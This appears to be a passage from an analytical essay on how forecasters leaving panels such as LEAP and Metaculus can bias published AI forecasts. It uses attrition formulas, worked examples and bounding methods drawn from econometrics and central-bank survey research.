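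Their later questions may have been harder, since other users' scores on the same questions worsened from 0.147 to 0.156. Relative to those users, the heavy users improved by about 0.006, much less than the 0.092 gap between heavy users and people who forecast once. Some of that gap could reflect the questions people chose, and some heavy users may have practised elsewhere before joining. Still, the figures fit better with good forecasters being more likely to stay than with people improving as they forecast more.

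Experiments on training test more directly whether people can learn to forecast, but the value of training remains uncertain, and a course isn't the same as a year of practice. The Good Judgment Project randomly assigned some forecasters to a course in probability. Karvetski and colleagues compared 214 newcomers who took it with 199 who had no training. The trained group wrote longer explanations and used more statistical reasoning, but the two groups' accuracy was almost identical, at -0.12 and -0.13. Atanasov and Himmelstein describe a different result from the Hybrid Forecasting Competition, where people who completed an optional course were clearly more accurate. The original researchers argued, partly from experimental data, that the course caused most of the difference.

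A panel could also keep its most dependable members without keeping its best forecasters. Finishing a survey every month probably takes conscientiousness, the tendency to be organised and hard-working. Among 311 of the forecasters whom Atanasov and Himmelstein studied, the more conscientious were slightly less accurate, with a correlation of 0.13. Intelligence test scores had a stronger link with accuracy, and people with higher scores were more accurate.

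A better test of talent would compare the first forecasts of people who later left with those of people who stayed, on the same questions and from the same week. All the forecasts would be equally fresh, and nobody would have had any practice in the panel. The Forecasting Research Institute could do this with LEAP, because some questions in the early surveys resolved within months and the institute knows who stopped answering. To measure the effect of practice, researchers could randomly give some members extra questions with quick feedback, then compare everyone on a new set. To measure the effect of freshness, they could ask a random half of a site's inactive forecasters to update, then compare the accuracy of the two halves.

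### Does general forecasting skill carry over to AI?

Superforecasters were active and unusually accurate in geopolitical tournaments. They have also left LEAP more slowly than most groups of experts. If their skill carried over to AI questions, a panel that lost experts and kept superforecasters might become more accurate.

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament provides a small test. Everyone forecast in 2022, so neither group could benefit from later news. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, four of the 38 resolved questions concerned AI benchmarks. Three were about language models' scores on MATH (competition mathematics problems), MMLU (a multiple-choice exam in dozens of subjects) and QuALITY (reading comprehension of long passages). The fourth was about AI reaching gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical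 Olympiad, which AI systems did in July 2025. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI, but the superforecasters did so by more on all four questions. Over all the resolved questions, superforecasters were about as accurate as experts forecasting in their own fields, so a difference in general forecasting skill doesn't explain this. The gap between the best and worst groups in the tournament was 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Both groups were far more accurate than a sample of the educated public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

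The experts' four wins on AI are weaker evidence than four independent wins would be, because rapid improvement in language models drove all four outcomes, and anyone who failed to expect it was likely to get all four wrong. The experts may also have been right about AI partly because they expected technology in general to advance quickly. They made larger errors than the superforecasters on two climate questions, apparently for the same reason. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had predicted 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. The tournament recruited experts from several fields, though, so different people may have made the AI and climate forecasts.

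The Forecasting Research Institute also found correlations close to zero between participants' accuracy on the resolved short-run questions and their estimates of various risks by 2100. It is unclear whether keeping only the people with the best short-term records would make a panel's long-run forecasts more accurate.

The results suggest that rules developed in geopolitical tournaments could backfire on AI questions. A minimum-activity rule would favour superforecasters over a lab researcher who answers only two surveys a year but may know more about the next generation of models. Weighting people by their record in geopolitics could have a similar effect. Atanasov and Himmelstein warn that there is little evidence outside geopolitics and economics on what makes a good forecaster, and call for research on whether expertise is more or less closely tied to accuracy in other fields.

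Uneven losses could also change the mix of a panel considerably. The published figures up to Wave 8 imply that the number of experts in LEAP fell by at most 4.3% a survey after Wave 3. If the number fell at that rate through Wave 36, and the number of superforecasters fell by 1% a survey, superforecasters would grow from about 18% of the two groups combined to about 39%. LEAP reports the groups separately, so readers can allow for this. They can't with a Metaculus median, because the site doesn't publish how many of the forecasters are AI researchers and how many are experienced generalists.

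This evidence doesn't show whether the experts who leave LEAP forecast AI better or worse than those who stay. The tournament compared experts with superforecasters, not with other experts. The panel would probably become less accurate if it lost researchers who were too busy working on new models to answer surveys, but it might become more accurate if it lost those who had stopped following the field.

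## Do leavers expect something different from AI?

Leavers could be as accurate as stayers and still expect something quite different from AI. Using the AI Digest's survey for 2025, Epoch AI compared respondents who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 with those who expected it later. (The survey defined this as unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.) People with early dates tended to forecast faster progress on AI benchmarks, but the two groups were about equally accurate over the year. If most of one group had dropped out, the survey's forecasts might have shifted towards the other group's views with very little change in accuracy.

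### Comparing first forecasts

Comparing the first forecasts of leavers and stayers could test for a difference in views as well as talent. Testing for a difference in views is easier because it doesn't require waiting for the questions to resolve. If the leavers' average forecast was lower, the panel has lost people who expected less from AI than those who remain.

On an open platform, the analyst also has to match people by when they joined. The analyst should compare Ines, who gave 2045 in January 2021, with people who first forecast that month and still update. Someone who joined in 2024 had already seen ChatGPT and might have given an earlier date for that reason alone.

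The test can't show how leavers' views have changed since they left. Suppose another forecaster entered 2045 in the same week as Ines, kept updating, and now forecasts 2031. Their first forecasts are identical, so the test finds no difference between them. Ines may also expect 2031 by now. Or she may have decided in 2023 that chatbots were a fad and stopped reading about AI, in which case she left because of a change of mind she never recorded.

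Nine months after first asking about AI's impact by 2040, LEAP repeated the question. The Forecasting Research Institute found that 74% of participants stayed within one level of their original forecast on the ten-level scale. Another 15% raised their forecast by more than one level, and 11% lowered it by more than one. The experts' average rose by only 0.20 because large individual changes in opposite directions mostly cancelled out. A leaver's forecast from the summer of 2025 is therefore only a rough guide to what that person would have said the following spring.

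### The LEAP question asked twice

The scale comes from a book by the forecaster Nate Silver and ranks technologies by their effect on society. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, level 8 one of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 one of the millennium, such as agriculture. Level 10 is comparable to the rise of humans. LEAP offered only levels 5 to 10, and panellists divided 100% probability among them. A panellist's expected level is the average of the six levels, weighted by those probabilities.

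Among people who completed both the first and eighth waves, the experts' mean rose from 7.86 to 8.06. The superforecasters' mean rose about twice as much, roughly halving the gap between the two groups. The public's mean barely changed, from 7.18 to 7.25. The share of experts who thought level 8 most likely grew from 38% to 53%. Superforecasters most often chose level 7 in the first wave and level 8 in the eighth.

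These are real changes of mind, but only among stayers. If Wave 1 was as large as possible, about 62% of the experts who completed it also completed Wave 8. For the average across all Wave 1 experts to have stayed flat, the other 38% would have had to lower their expected level by about a third of a level while the stayers raised theirs. That seems unlikely, because everyone was exposed to the same nine months of AI news, but LEAP's data can't rule it out.

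The leavers' first forecasts are easier to pin down, at least in principle. The mean of everyone in Wave 1 is a weighted average of the stayers' mean and the leavers' mean, which rearranges to:

leavers' mean = (mean of all − share of stayers × mean of stayers) ÷ share of leavers

The stayers' mean is 7.86 and their share is about 0.62. The missing number is the Wave 1 mean for all experts. Murphy and colleagues report that the experts gave an average probability of 63% to level 8 or above, 32% to level 9 or above, and 16% to level 6 or below. It follows that level 7 got 21% and level 8 got 31%. But their written results combine levels 9 and 10, and also levels 5 and 6. Putting all this into the formula for an average gives:

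mean of all = 7.79 + probability of level 10 − probability of level 5

So the leavers expected more from AI than the stayers if level 10 got over 7 percentage points more than level 5, and less if the difference was smaller. The table gives the result for some possible splits.

| Probability of level 10 | Probability of level 5 | Mean of all Wave 1 experts | Leavers' mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 16% | 7.63 | 7.25 |
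| 10% | 8% | 7.81 | 7.73 |
| 10% | 3% | 7.86 | 7.86 |
| 10% | 0% | 7.89 | 7.94 |
| 32% | 0% | 8.11 | 8.52 |

The first and last rows are the extremes that the published percentages allow, and neither is believable. The middle rows are better guesses. In Wave 8, experts gave 24% to level 9 and 11% to level 10. If they divided the top two levels in the same proportion in Wave 1, level 10 got about 10%. Level 5, which LEAP illustrated with a leading brand of windshield wipers, probably got less than half of the 16% that it shared with level 6. On those assumptions, the leavers' mean was between 7.73 and 7.94, at most about 0.13 above or below the stayers' mean. If only about 300 experts completed Wave 1, the stayers' share was about 70% and all of these gaps are about a quarter larger.

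Even this narrower range is uncertain, because the three percentages are rounded to whole numbers and each could be off by up to half a point. Dividing by the leavers' share of 0.38 magnifies any error, so rounding alone could move the leavers' mean by about 0.05. That error would shrink to about 0.02 if the institute published the Wave 1 mean to two decimal places.

A bigger worry is that the two means may use different weights. Murphy and colleagues normally weight their expert results to match the people they invited, but the institute doesn't say whether it weighted the 7.86. If it didn't, and weighting lowers the experts' mean by just 0.05, the subtraction would make the leavers look 0.13 lower than the stayers even if both groups had given the same forecasts.

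The weighting problem doesn't arise for superforecasters, because the institute never reweights them. But only about seven of them seem to have left, and we couldn't infer much about anyone else from their average.

The institute could avoid the subtraction by averaging the leavers' own answers, which it has on file. It could also use the other Wave 1 questions. For one of these, experts forecast the best AI score by the end of 2030 on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. The middle half of the experts' median forecasts ran from 60% to 90%, which implies a standard deviation of about 22 points if the forecasts followed a bell curve. With 211 stayers and 128 leavers, the two averages would have to differ by about five points to be distinguishable from chance, so a full comparison might miss a smaller difference in views.

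### The researchers who answered in 2016

A cruder version of the test is possible with the machine-learning researchers surveyed in 2016. Zhang and colleagues could follow 49 of the 352 to 2019. In the 2016 survey, those 49 as a group gave a date of 2062 for human-level machine intelligence, compared with 2058 for all 352, so they started out slightly more sceptical.

If those dates were simple averages, which they aren't quite, the other 303 people would average about 2057. A five-year gap is small on a question where individual answers can differ by decades, and with only 49 people in one group, it could easily be chance. Some of the 303 also weren't leavers, because they replied in 2019 but didn't give usable answers. The result doesn't support the idea that enthusiasts were more likely to return, but it's far too weak to show that they were less likely to.

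It also illustrates how first forecasts can miss differences that develop later. By 2019 the 49 had moved to a date 16 years later than the one given by the new sample of researchers surveyed that year. If the leavers had come to think like the new sample, the gap between them and the 49 would have grown from four years in 2016 to 16 in 2019, though some of the 16-year gap may come from the different wording of the question.

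Stein-Perlman and Grace's 2022 follow-up of the researchers surveyed in 2016 would allow a six-year comparison. By 2022, leavers' first forecasts from 2016 would be an even poorer guide to their current views, because opinion in the field was about to shift quickly. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the date by which researchers gave such machines a 50% chance of existing moved from 2060 to 2047.

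### Why a difference would spread across questions

If leavers do differ in their views of AI, the difference probably affects more than one question, because a person's general outlook seems to influence many of their answers. In the AI Digest's survey, people who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 also forecast higher benchmark scores for the end of 2025, including on FrontierMath.

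Suppose a panel has 100 members, and half of them expect human-level AI by 2030. These 50 forecast a score of 50% on FrontierMath and 70% on OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks. The other 50 forecast 30% and 50%, so the panel's averages are 40% and 60%. If 25 of the members with lower forecasts leave, the averages rise to about 43% and 63%. Both rise because those members left, and nobody has changed their mind, but a reader might take the second rise as confirmation of the first.

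A longer survey would contain more such rises, and they would look even more convincing. Real news about AI can also raise many forecasts together, so the pattern alone doesn't show whether forecasters learned something new or someone left the panel.

Epoch AI points out that a person can expect benchmark scores to rise quickly and still expect human-level AI to take decades, if they think benchmarks are a poor measure of progress towards it. According to the review, this view of benchmarks is a crucial difference between Eli Lifland, a co-author of the fast-takeoff scenario *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, who has argued for timelines of several decades. If people like Erdil left a panel, its forecast for general AI could change a lot while its benchmark forecasts changed little.

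In LEAP, superforecasters usually expect slower progress than experts when the groups disagree, but there are also exceptions. In the first three waves, the median superforecaster expected driverless cars to provide 8% of American ride-hailing trips in 2030, and the median expert expected 20%. But superforecasters expected AI-discovered drugs to bring in 45% of sales of recently approved drugs in 2040, and experts expected 25%. If experts left the panel and superforecasters stayed, the combined forecast would fall for cars and rise for drugs. Murphy and colleagues found a similar exception among the public, who expected less progress than experts on most questions but gave a higher probability to the fastest of three scenarios for 2030.

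A panel's accuracy may not show what kind of people it has lost. In the AI Digest's survey, respondents with later timelines scored slightly better than those with earlier ones, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. This may be because neither outlook was right about everything. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of software engineering, the median forecast was 88% and the result was 80.9%. On Cybench, a cybersecurity test, the median forecast was 62% and the result was 82%. Losing the people who expected the fastest progress would probably have improved the first forecast and worsened the second.

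### Who might be leaving

People who expect human-level AI soon may stay because they care more about the subject. The AI Digest found most of its respondents through posts on X and a monthly newsletter, so they were presumably interested in AI already. Half of the respondents expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030, and three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that it would lead to extremely bad outcomes, such as human extinction. Over a year later, LEAP asked its paid experts about a system that only had to beat most professionals at non-physical work. Their median date was 2050, assuming such a system arrives this century, even though this looks like an easier target. Interest in AI therefore probably does go with shorter timelines, but this is evidence about who starts a survey, and the people who stay may have other reasons.

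Two earlier surveys also found links between people's views on AI and whether they took part. According to Murphy and colleagues, Müller and Bostrom found in 2014 that experts in theoretical AI were more likely to reply and to worry about AI's effects. Respondents to the 2016 survey had fewer citations and less time in the field than people who didn't reply, and both characteristics were associated with predicting earlier dates for human-level AI. In the 2023 survey, most groups of researchers responded at similar rates, so the pattern isn't universal. None of these results concerns people who had already joined a panel.

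The opposite could happen if people with short timelines leave because they are busy building AI. Staff at the top labs were less likely than other invitees to join LEAP, and industry staff may have had the largest early losses of any expert group. But losing industry staff wouldn't necessarily change the forecasts. Murphy and colleagues compared computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy experts in pairs across dozens of forecasts. They found statistically significant differences in 32 of 408 comparisons, or 7.8%, when chance alone would produce about 5%. If the groups forecast alike, losing more of one than another would barely change the panel's aggregate forecast.

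That is reassuring about industry experts in general, but less so about the people closest to new models. Only 20 of LEAP's 76 industry experts worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. The leaders of such companies were predicting human-level or superhuman AI by 2026 to 2029, far sooner than most of the panel. If some of the 20 shared that view and then became too busy to answer, the average for all 76 might hardly show it.

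The clearest link between forecasters' views and whether they stay appears when experts are compared with superforecasters. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, about half of the experts dropped out, compared with about a fifth of the superforecasters. Superforecasters have also left LEAP more slowly than experts. Across 68 LEAP forecasts with a clear direction of progress, superforecasters expected significantly less progress than experts in 26% and significantly more in 4%. Attrition therefore tends to shift an aggregate of both groups towards slower progress. But the two groups have different habits, so this doesn't show that an expert with short timelines is more likely to leave than an expert with long ones.

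Sceptics might also leave because they find the questions boring. Someone who thinks general AI is a century away could reasonably lose patience with a monthly survey about it. The closest evidence comes from the few dozen people who explained their forecasts in the AI Digest's survey. On RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems, people with the highest forecasts tended to give specific arguments, while those with the lowest tended to write very little. Epoch AI gives the example "this was a naive guess". If people who put in less effort are also more likely to leave, the panel would lose some of the forecasters who expect the slowest progress. But sceptics can also be very engaged, like the LEAP expert who described the rapid-progress scenario as "unhinged".

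LEAP's public sample also provides evidence against a simple link between weak forecasting and scepticism about AI. Murphy and colleagues divided 832 members of the public by their accuracy in an earlier study. The more accurate half expected less progress than the other half on 28% of the AI forecasts and more on 22%, with no clear difference on the rest. So a panel that mostly lost its weaker forecasters wouldn't necessarily become more bullish or more sceptical about AI. The result may not apply to experts, who take part for different reasons.

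Finally, people may leave for reasons unrelated to their views on AI, such as changing jobs, having a baby or losing a password. The similar forecasts across professions, the small gap among the 2016 researchers and the likely range for LEAP's leavers are all consistent with this, but also with a modest difference in either direction. For LEAP's experts, I think little or no difference in average first forecasts is most likely, and I have very little confidence in any particular direction.

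Several of these explanations could also be true at once. Suppose busy believers and bored sceptics leave LEAP in equal numbers. The leavers' mean forecast would match the stayers', so the basic test would find no difference, but the people with the most extreme views would be gone. Later surveys would show less disagreement, and readers might conclude that experts were converging. Disagreement between experts accounted for 51% of the total variation in LEAP's early forecasts, so attrition could remove a lot of it. To check, the institute could compare the spread of leavers' and stayers' first forecasts, including the share of each group that thought level 9 or 10 most likely and the share that chose level 7 or below.

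## How far can departures alone move an aggregate?

The Forecasting Research Institute hasn't published the forecasts of people who left LEAP's panel. But the number who left, and how much their forecasts differed from those of the people who stayed, limit how far their absence could have moved the panel's average.

### Changes of mind and changes of membership

Suppose 200 people forecast the year general AI will arrive. Of these, 120 say 2045 and 80 say 2055, so the published mean is 2049. If the 80 then leave and the other 120 repeat their forecasts in the next wave, the published mean moves four years earlier, to 2045, although nobody changed their mind.

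Usually some stayers also revise their forecasts, and new people join. To separate these effects, write each wave's mean in terms of the stayers' mean:

first mean = stayers' first mean − share of leavers × (stayers' first mean − leavers' first mean)

second mean = stayers' second mean + share of entrants × (entrants' mean − stayers' second mean)

Entrants are people who forecast only at the second date. The share of leavers is their share of the first wave, and the share of entrants is their share of the second. Subtracting the first line from the second gives:

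change in the mean = change among stayers + share of leavers × (stayers' first mean − leavers' first mean) + share of entrants × (entrants' mean − stayers' second mean)

In the example, 40% of the group left and the stayers' mean date was ten years earlier than the leavers', so the departures moved the mean four years earlier (0.4 × −10 = −4).

Only the change among stayers comes from people changing their minds. The rest is a composition effect, and it can be large enough to reverse the direction of the published change. Suppose the 120 stayers move from 2045 to 2048, while 40 newcomers, a quarter of the second wave, say 2044. The departures lower the mean from 2049 to 2045, the stayers' revisions raise it to 2048, and the newcomers lower it to 2047. The published mean is then two years earlier, even though the stayers moved their forecasts three years later.

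The full formula works only for means, but an analyst can measure the effect of departures on any aggregate by comparing the stayers' first aggregate with that of the whole group. For example, the aggregate date for human-level machine intelligence was 2058 among all the machine-learning researchers surveyed in 2016. Among the 49 whom Zhang and colleagues could follow to 2019, it was 2062 in 2016 and 2076 in 2019. Comparing the whole group's 2016 date with the 49 people's 2019 date would have shown a shift of 18 years, four from the change in membership and 14 from the 49 people's new answers.

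If the 38% of LEAP's experts who left differed from those who stayed by an average of 0.13 levels, the largest gap that seems likely, their departure would have moved the group's average by about 0.05 of a level. By comparison, the average among those who stayed rose by 0.20.

### When some people are only more likely to leave

Organisers can't sort a panel in advance into people who will stay and people who will leave. Each member has some probability of answering the next wave, which survey researchers call a response propensity. If members who expect AI later have higher propensities, the people who remain will give too late a date on average. The size of the error is:

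bias of the remnant's mean = covariance of response propensity and view ÷ average response propensity

The remnant is the group still active after most of the early forecasters have stopped. Covariance measures how much two quantities rise and fall together. It equals their correlation multiplied by both of their standard deviations.

The formula follows from weighting each person's view by their propensity. Someone with a propensity of 0.8 is four times as likely to be in the remnant as someone with a propensity of 0.2, so in a large group the remnant's mean is the average of propensity times view, divided by the average propensity. The average of propensity times view equals the average propensity times the average view, plus the covariance of propensity and view. Dividing by the average propensity gives the whole group's mean plus the bias, which is the covariance divided by the average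 propensity.

Suppose the correlation between propensity and forecast date is 0.2, the propensities have an average of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.3, and the dates have a standard deviation of ten years. The bias is then 0.2 × 0.3 × 10 ÷ 0.5, or 1.2 years.

A panel of 200 could produce these figures if half its members were committed and half were not. Committed members each have an 80% chance of answering the next wave, and their mean date is 2052. The others each have a 20% chance, and their mean is 2048. The whole panel's mean is 2050, but the mean among those who answer the next wave, about 80 committed members and 20 others, is 2051.2.

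This bias would be hard to spot in the panel's records, because the institute can see only who answered, not each forecaster's propensity to answer. In the example, the correlation between answering and the first forecast would be about 0.12, which is not statistically significant in a group of 200. A standard test might well show no link between views and attrition even when the panel's mean was off by more than a year.

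The bias also changes as a panel ages. If each half's chance of staying doesn't change, about 64 committed members and four others are left after another wave, and the mean is about 2051.8. The mean can't go above 2052, the value it would reach if only committed members remained. A panel that loses people quickly and then stabilizes could therefore be wrong about the date but fairly reliable about later changes in it. The early waves are the hardest to compare because the bias is still growing.

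The same departures can bias one question and barely affect another, because the bias in the formula depends on the correlation between staying and the answer to each question. Bernhardt, Munro and Wolcott studied the Current Population Survey, the monthly household survey behind America's employment statistics. They found that as more households refused to answer, the survey increasingly understated the share of adults working or looking for work. This growing understatement accounts for 10% of the reported fall in that share between 2000 and 2020. But the refusals had little effect on the unemployment rate. The researchers estimated what the missing households were doing from the answers those households gave in nearby months. That method would work less well for forecasts about AI, which go out of date much faster.

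### Why a larger crowd doesn't help

Under the formula, the bias doesn't depend on the number of forecasters. If the panel in the example had 20,000 members instead of 200, about 10,000 would answer the next wave, and their mean would still be 2051.2.

A larger panel reduces random error. If 100 people remain, the standard error of the mean is about one year, so the whole panel's true mean of 2050 is still plausible. If 10,000 remain, the standard error is about a tenth of a year, and the usual 95% interval runs from about 2051.0 to 2051.4, which excludes the true mean. A random sample of 70 members, all of whom answered, would typically give an estimate about as close to the true mean as the one from those 10,000 volunteers.

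Econometricians call this an identification problem because it would remain even with unlimited data of the same kind. Manski (2026) argues in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* that such problems are often more serious than sampling error. Recruiting another thousand forecasters who stay or leave in the same way would not solve the problem, but persuading more of the existing forecasters to stay could.

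Departures can also move an aggregate by chance, but this effect is smaller in larger groups. If 80 of the 200 leave for reasons unrelated to their forecasts, and the dates again have a standard deviation of ten years, the mean will typically shift by about 0.6 years in either direction. In the panel of 20,000, it would shift by about 0.06 years. Some AI timeline questions in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had only about 15 expert forecasts. If five of those experts left at random, with the same standard deviation, the mean of the other ten would typically differ from the original by nearly two years, so chance alone could explain a shift of that size.

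### Limits that need no assumptions

An analyst usually can't calculate the bias, because it depends on what the forecasters who left think now. But the analyst can still work out the largest and smallest values the full group's mean could have.

*Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) explains the method with an example that Manski first used in 1989. Researchers interview a random sample of homeless people and want to know what proportion have a home six months later, but by then they can find only some of the sample. They get the lowest possible proportion by assuming that everyone they couldn't find is still homeless, and the highest by assuming that all of those people now have homes.

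Suppose 40% of a panel has left and the remaining forecasters give an event an average probability of 30%. The full panel's mean would be 18% (0.6 × 30%) if everyone who left would now say 0%, and 58% (18% + 40%) if they would all say 100%. This range is 40 points wide whatever the remaining forecasters say, because 40% of the panel is missing. Narrowing it requires new answers or a further assumption.

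The wide range allows for cases nobody would expect, such as every leaver saying 0%. Publishing only the 30% is fine as a description of the stayers, but as an estimate for the whole panel it relies on the leavers also averaging 30%. Analysts commonly justify this by assuming that the leavers' forecasts are missing at random, meaning that after allowing for recorded characteristics, such as profession, leaving is unrelated to the forecast the person would now give. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* points out that the data can't refute this assumption, since the only evidence against it would be the missing forecasts.

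Many researchers dislike publishing ranges and prefer a single estimate even when it is poorly supported. Manski calls the result "incredible certitude" and thinks researchers should show how much each added assumption narrows the range. People who disagree about why forecasters leave can all accept the range of 18% to 58%. But a range that wide is little help in making a decision, so most readers will want assumptions that narrow it, and they should be able to see which ones were used.

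Departures create more uncertainty on questions that ask for a date, because someone who left might have answered 2060 or 5000, and the full group's mean therefore has no upper limit. An analyst could set a limit by capping every forecast at 2199, when the Metaculus question on general AI closes. If the 60% who stayed averaged 2045, and the other 40% could say anything from 2027 to 2199, the full group's mean would lie between about 2038 and 2107.

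### Why medians are usually safer

The effect of a missing forecast on the median depends on which side of the median it falls, not how far away it is. The median can therefore be usefully bounded even when the range of possible answers is unlimited.

If 20 people leave a panel of 100, the full panel's median forecast must lie between the 37.5th and 62.5th percentiles of the forecasts from the 80 who stayed. The full panel's median is around the 50th forecast, counting up from the lowest. If the 20 missing forecasts are all at the top, the 50th forecast overall is also the 50th among the stayers, which is their 62.5th percentile. If the missing forecasts are all at the bottom, it is the 30th among the stayers, which is their 37.5th percentile.

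The table shows how the limits widen as more people leave.

| Share missing | Width of the range for a mean probability | Range for the median, in percentiles of the stayers' forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 points | 44th to 56th |
| 20% | 20 points | 37.5th to 62.5th |
| One third | 33 points | 25th to 75th |
| 40% | 40 points | 17th to 83rd |
| More than half | More than 50 points | No limit |

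When a third of a panel is missing, the full group's median could be anywhere within the middle half of the stayers' forecasts. In LEAP's early FrontierMath forecasts, the middle half ran from 60% to 90%. If the stayers in a panel that had lost a third of its members gave those forecasts, the possible range for the median would be 30 points, only slightly narrower than the 33 points for a mean. With 20% missing and a similar spread of forecasts, the range would be about 14 points for the median and 20 for the mean. The median's advantage on percentage questions is therefore modest, and it disappears if many people leave.

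The median's advantage over the mean is much larger for dates. Suppose 49 people give an average date of 2045 and one person says 2195, which makes the mean 2048. If the person who said 2195 leaves, the mean drops by three years, while the median hardly moves.

Medians can still jump if a panel has two camps. Suppose 55 people say 2030 and 45 say 2060, so the median is 2030. If 11 people from the larger camp leave, 44 people say 2030 and 45 say 2060, and the median becomes 2060. The mean moves by less than two years, from about 2043.5 to 2045.2. Real forecasts are rarely divided this neatly, but when few people hold views near the middle, a small loss of members can move the median a long way. A chart of the individual forecasts would show whether a panel has such a gap.

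If more than half of a group has left, the remaining members' forecasts put no limit on the whole group's current median. This was true of the researchers from the 2016 survey, only 14% of whom gave usable answers in 2019. At least 62% of the LEAP experts who completed the first wave also completed the eighth, so the current median of the whole first-wave group lies between about the 19th and 81st percentiles of the remaining experts' Wave 8 forecasts.

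### A narrower range for changing panels

Economists have dealt with these problems for decades. *Forecast Combination With Entry and Exit of Experts* (Capistrán and Timmermann, 2008) lists several major surveys of economic forecasters whose members constantly leave, join and come back. Even so, the most common aggregate is a simple average of the forecasts submitted in each round.

In *Do Survey Joiners and Leavers Differ from Regular Participants?*, Clements (2021) explains why Engelberg, Manski and Williams warned against reading changes in a survey panel's average forecast as changes of belief. An analyst could safely ignore the panel's changing membership if the organisers recruited at random from a stable population of forecasters and if members' decisions to reply were unrelated to the inflation they expected. Engelberg and colleagues knew of no evidence for either condition. Both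 would be even harder to defend for AI forecasts on an open platform, where people choose to join and the population of interested people keeps growing.

They gave a range, assuming that the people who missed a round had changed their forecasts by no more than the most extreme revisions among those who answered both times. This assumption is weaker than missing at random.

Suppose ten people forecast when general AI will arrive. Six answer two waves in a row, and their forecasts move one year earlier on average, with individual revisions ranging from three years earlier to one year later. The other four answer only the first wave. If all four would have moved three years earlier, the average revision for the ten is 1.8 years earlier. If all four would have moved one year later, it is 0.2 years earlier. The average forecast moves earlier in either case, so the missing answers make only the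 size of the change uncertain. For anyone who answers only the second wave, the analyst uses the same range of revisions to work back to the missing first answer.

*Analysis of aggregated inflation expectations based on the ECB SPF survey* (Oinonen and Paloviita, 2014) applied this method to 15 years of inflation forecasts from the European Central Bank's quarterly survey. The ranges were fairly narrow until the end of 2007. In the last quarter of 2008, just after Lehman Brothers collapsed, the average revision to the one-year forecast was between −0.88 and −0.24 percentage points, so expected inflation had clearly fallen, whatever the absent forecasters thought. In the third quarter of 2009, the range ran from −0.42 to +0.58, so the full group's expectations could have risen or fallen.

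One weakness of the method is that a single forecaster with an unusual revision can make the range much wider. Clements raises the opposite concern, that the assumption may be too cautious if people who miss rounds differ systematically from people who don't. For example, a forecaster who left because their view of AI had changed dramatically might have revised by more than anyone who stayed.

### What turnover has done to real averages

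Oinonen and Paloviita also compared the average revision among all respondents with the average among people who had answered two quarters in a row. In a typical quarter, about 52 people gave a one-year inflation forecast, eight of the previous quarter's respondents were missing, and eight others had joined or returned. Even so, the two averages were nearly the same throughout, including during the financial crisis.

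Eight people are about 15% of the group, so if their inflation forecasts were 0.1 percentage points higher than everyone else's, their absence would lower the average by only 0.015 points. Their replacements may well have had similar views, since many had only skipped a round, and that would cancel some of the effect.

Permanent departures from the American Survey of Professional Forecasters have mattered even less. In 96 quarterly surveys from 1991 to 2014, Clements counted an average of 39 respondents per survey, with 1.4 leaving for good and 1.4 joining. He found that the average forecasts of people about to leave differed most for economic growth in the current quarter, by about 0.036 percentage points. Multiplying that by the leavers' share of the panel gives an effect on the overall average of roughly a thousandth of a percentage point. A few surveys, however, had far more newcomers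 than usual.

These results are reassuring about averages of short-run economic forecasts, but they don't carry over easily to AI. Economists forecasting next year's inflation share recent data and soon learn the outcome, while forecasts of general AI can differ by decades. If the missing 15% had predicted dates ten years later than everyone else's, their departure would make the mean a year and a half earlier. It is unknown whether LEAP or Metaculus loses people with such different views, and the central-bank evidence doesn't rule it out.

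### Artificial jumps in spread and tails

Along with an average, many organisations report how uncertain the forecasters are and how likely they think extreme outcomes are. Turnover can distort these additional figures even when it barely changes the average.

The European Central Bank asks forecasters to assign probabilities to ranges of inflation, and analysts often average the answers into one combined distribution. Johnson and colleagues explain that this distribution can jump when someone with unusual or very uncertain forecasts enters or leaves, even if the economic outlook is the same. Suppose nine people expect general AI in 2045 and a tenth expects it in 2085, each with a standard deviation of five years. The combined distribution has a mean of 2049 and a standard deviation of 13 years. When the tenth person leaves, the mean moves to 2045 and the standard deviation falls to five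 years, which makes the group seem far more certain even though no individual has become more certain.

A departure can change the tails of an aggregate just as abruptly. If four people give a 1% chance that general AI arrives within a year and a fifth gives 26%, their average is 6%, and it falls to 1% when the fifth person leaves. The median is 1% either way, but a reader interested in unlikely, serious outcomes may care more about the average, because the median doesn't depend on how high the highest forecast is.

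*Weighted Averages of Individual Measures of Uncertainty* by López-Pérez (2015) measures the effect of departures on uncertainty in the European Central Bank's survey. His index is highest when forecasters spread probability evenly over all the ranges and lowest when they put it all in one. The bank received 49 usable distributions for economic growth two years ahead in the second quarter of 2005, and 35 in the next quarter. If those who didn't reply in the third quarter were more confident than the others, average uncertainty would have risen without anyone becoming less sure. Many were probably on holiday, since Oinonen and Paloviita found that participation tends to dip in the third quarter.

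López-Pérez removed the effect of changing membership by using only the people who answered both surveys in each consecutive pair. He then correlated the changes in their average uncertainty with the changes for all respondents. The correlations ranged from 0.50 to 0.71 across forecasts of inflation, growth and unemployment, so changes among people who answered both surveys accounted for between a quarter and a half of the variation in the changes for all respondents.

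The differences also built up over time. Between 2002 and 2007, uncertainty about inflation and unemployment clearly fell among matched forecasters, but the figures for all respondents showed little or no decline. An index of expected share-price volatility in the euro area was also much lower in 2007 than in 2002, which supports the matched figures. These figures are still imperfect, because people who answer every quarter may change their minds differently from people who answer occasionally.

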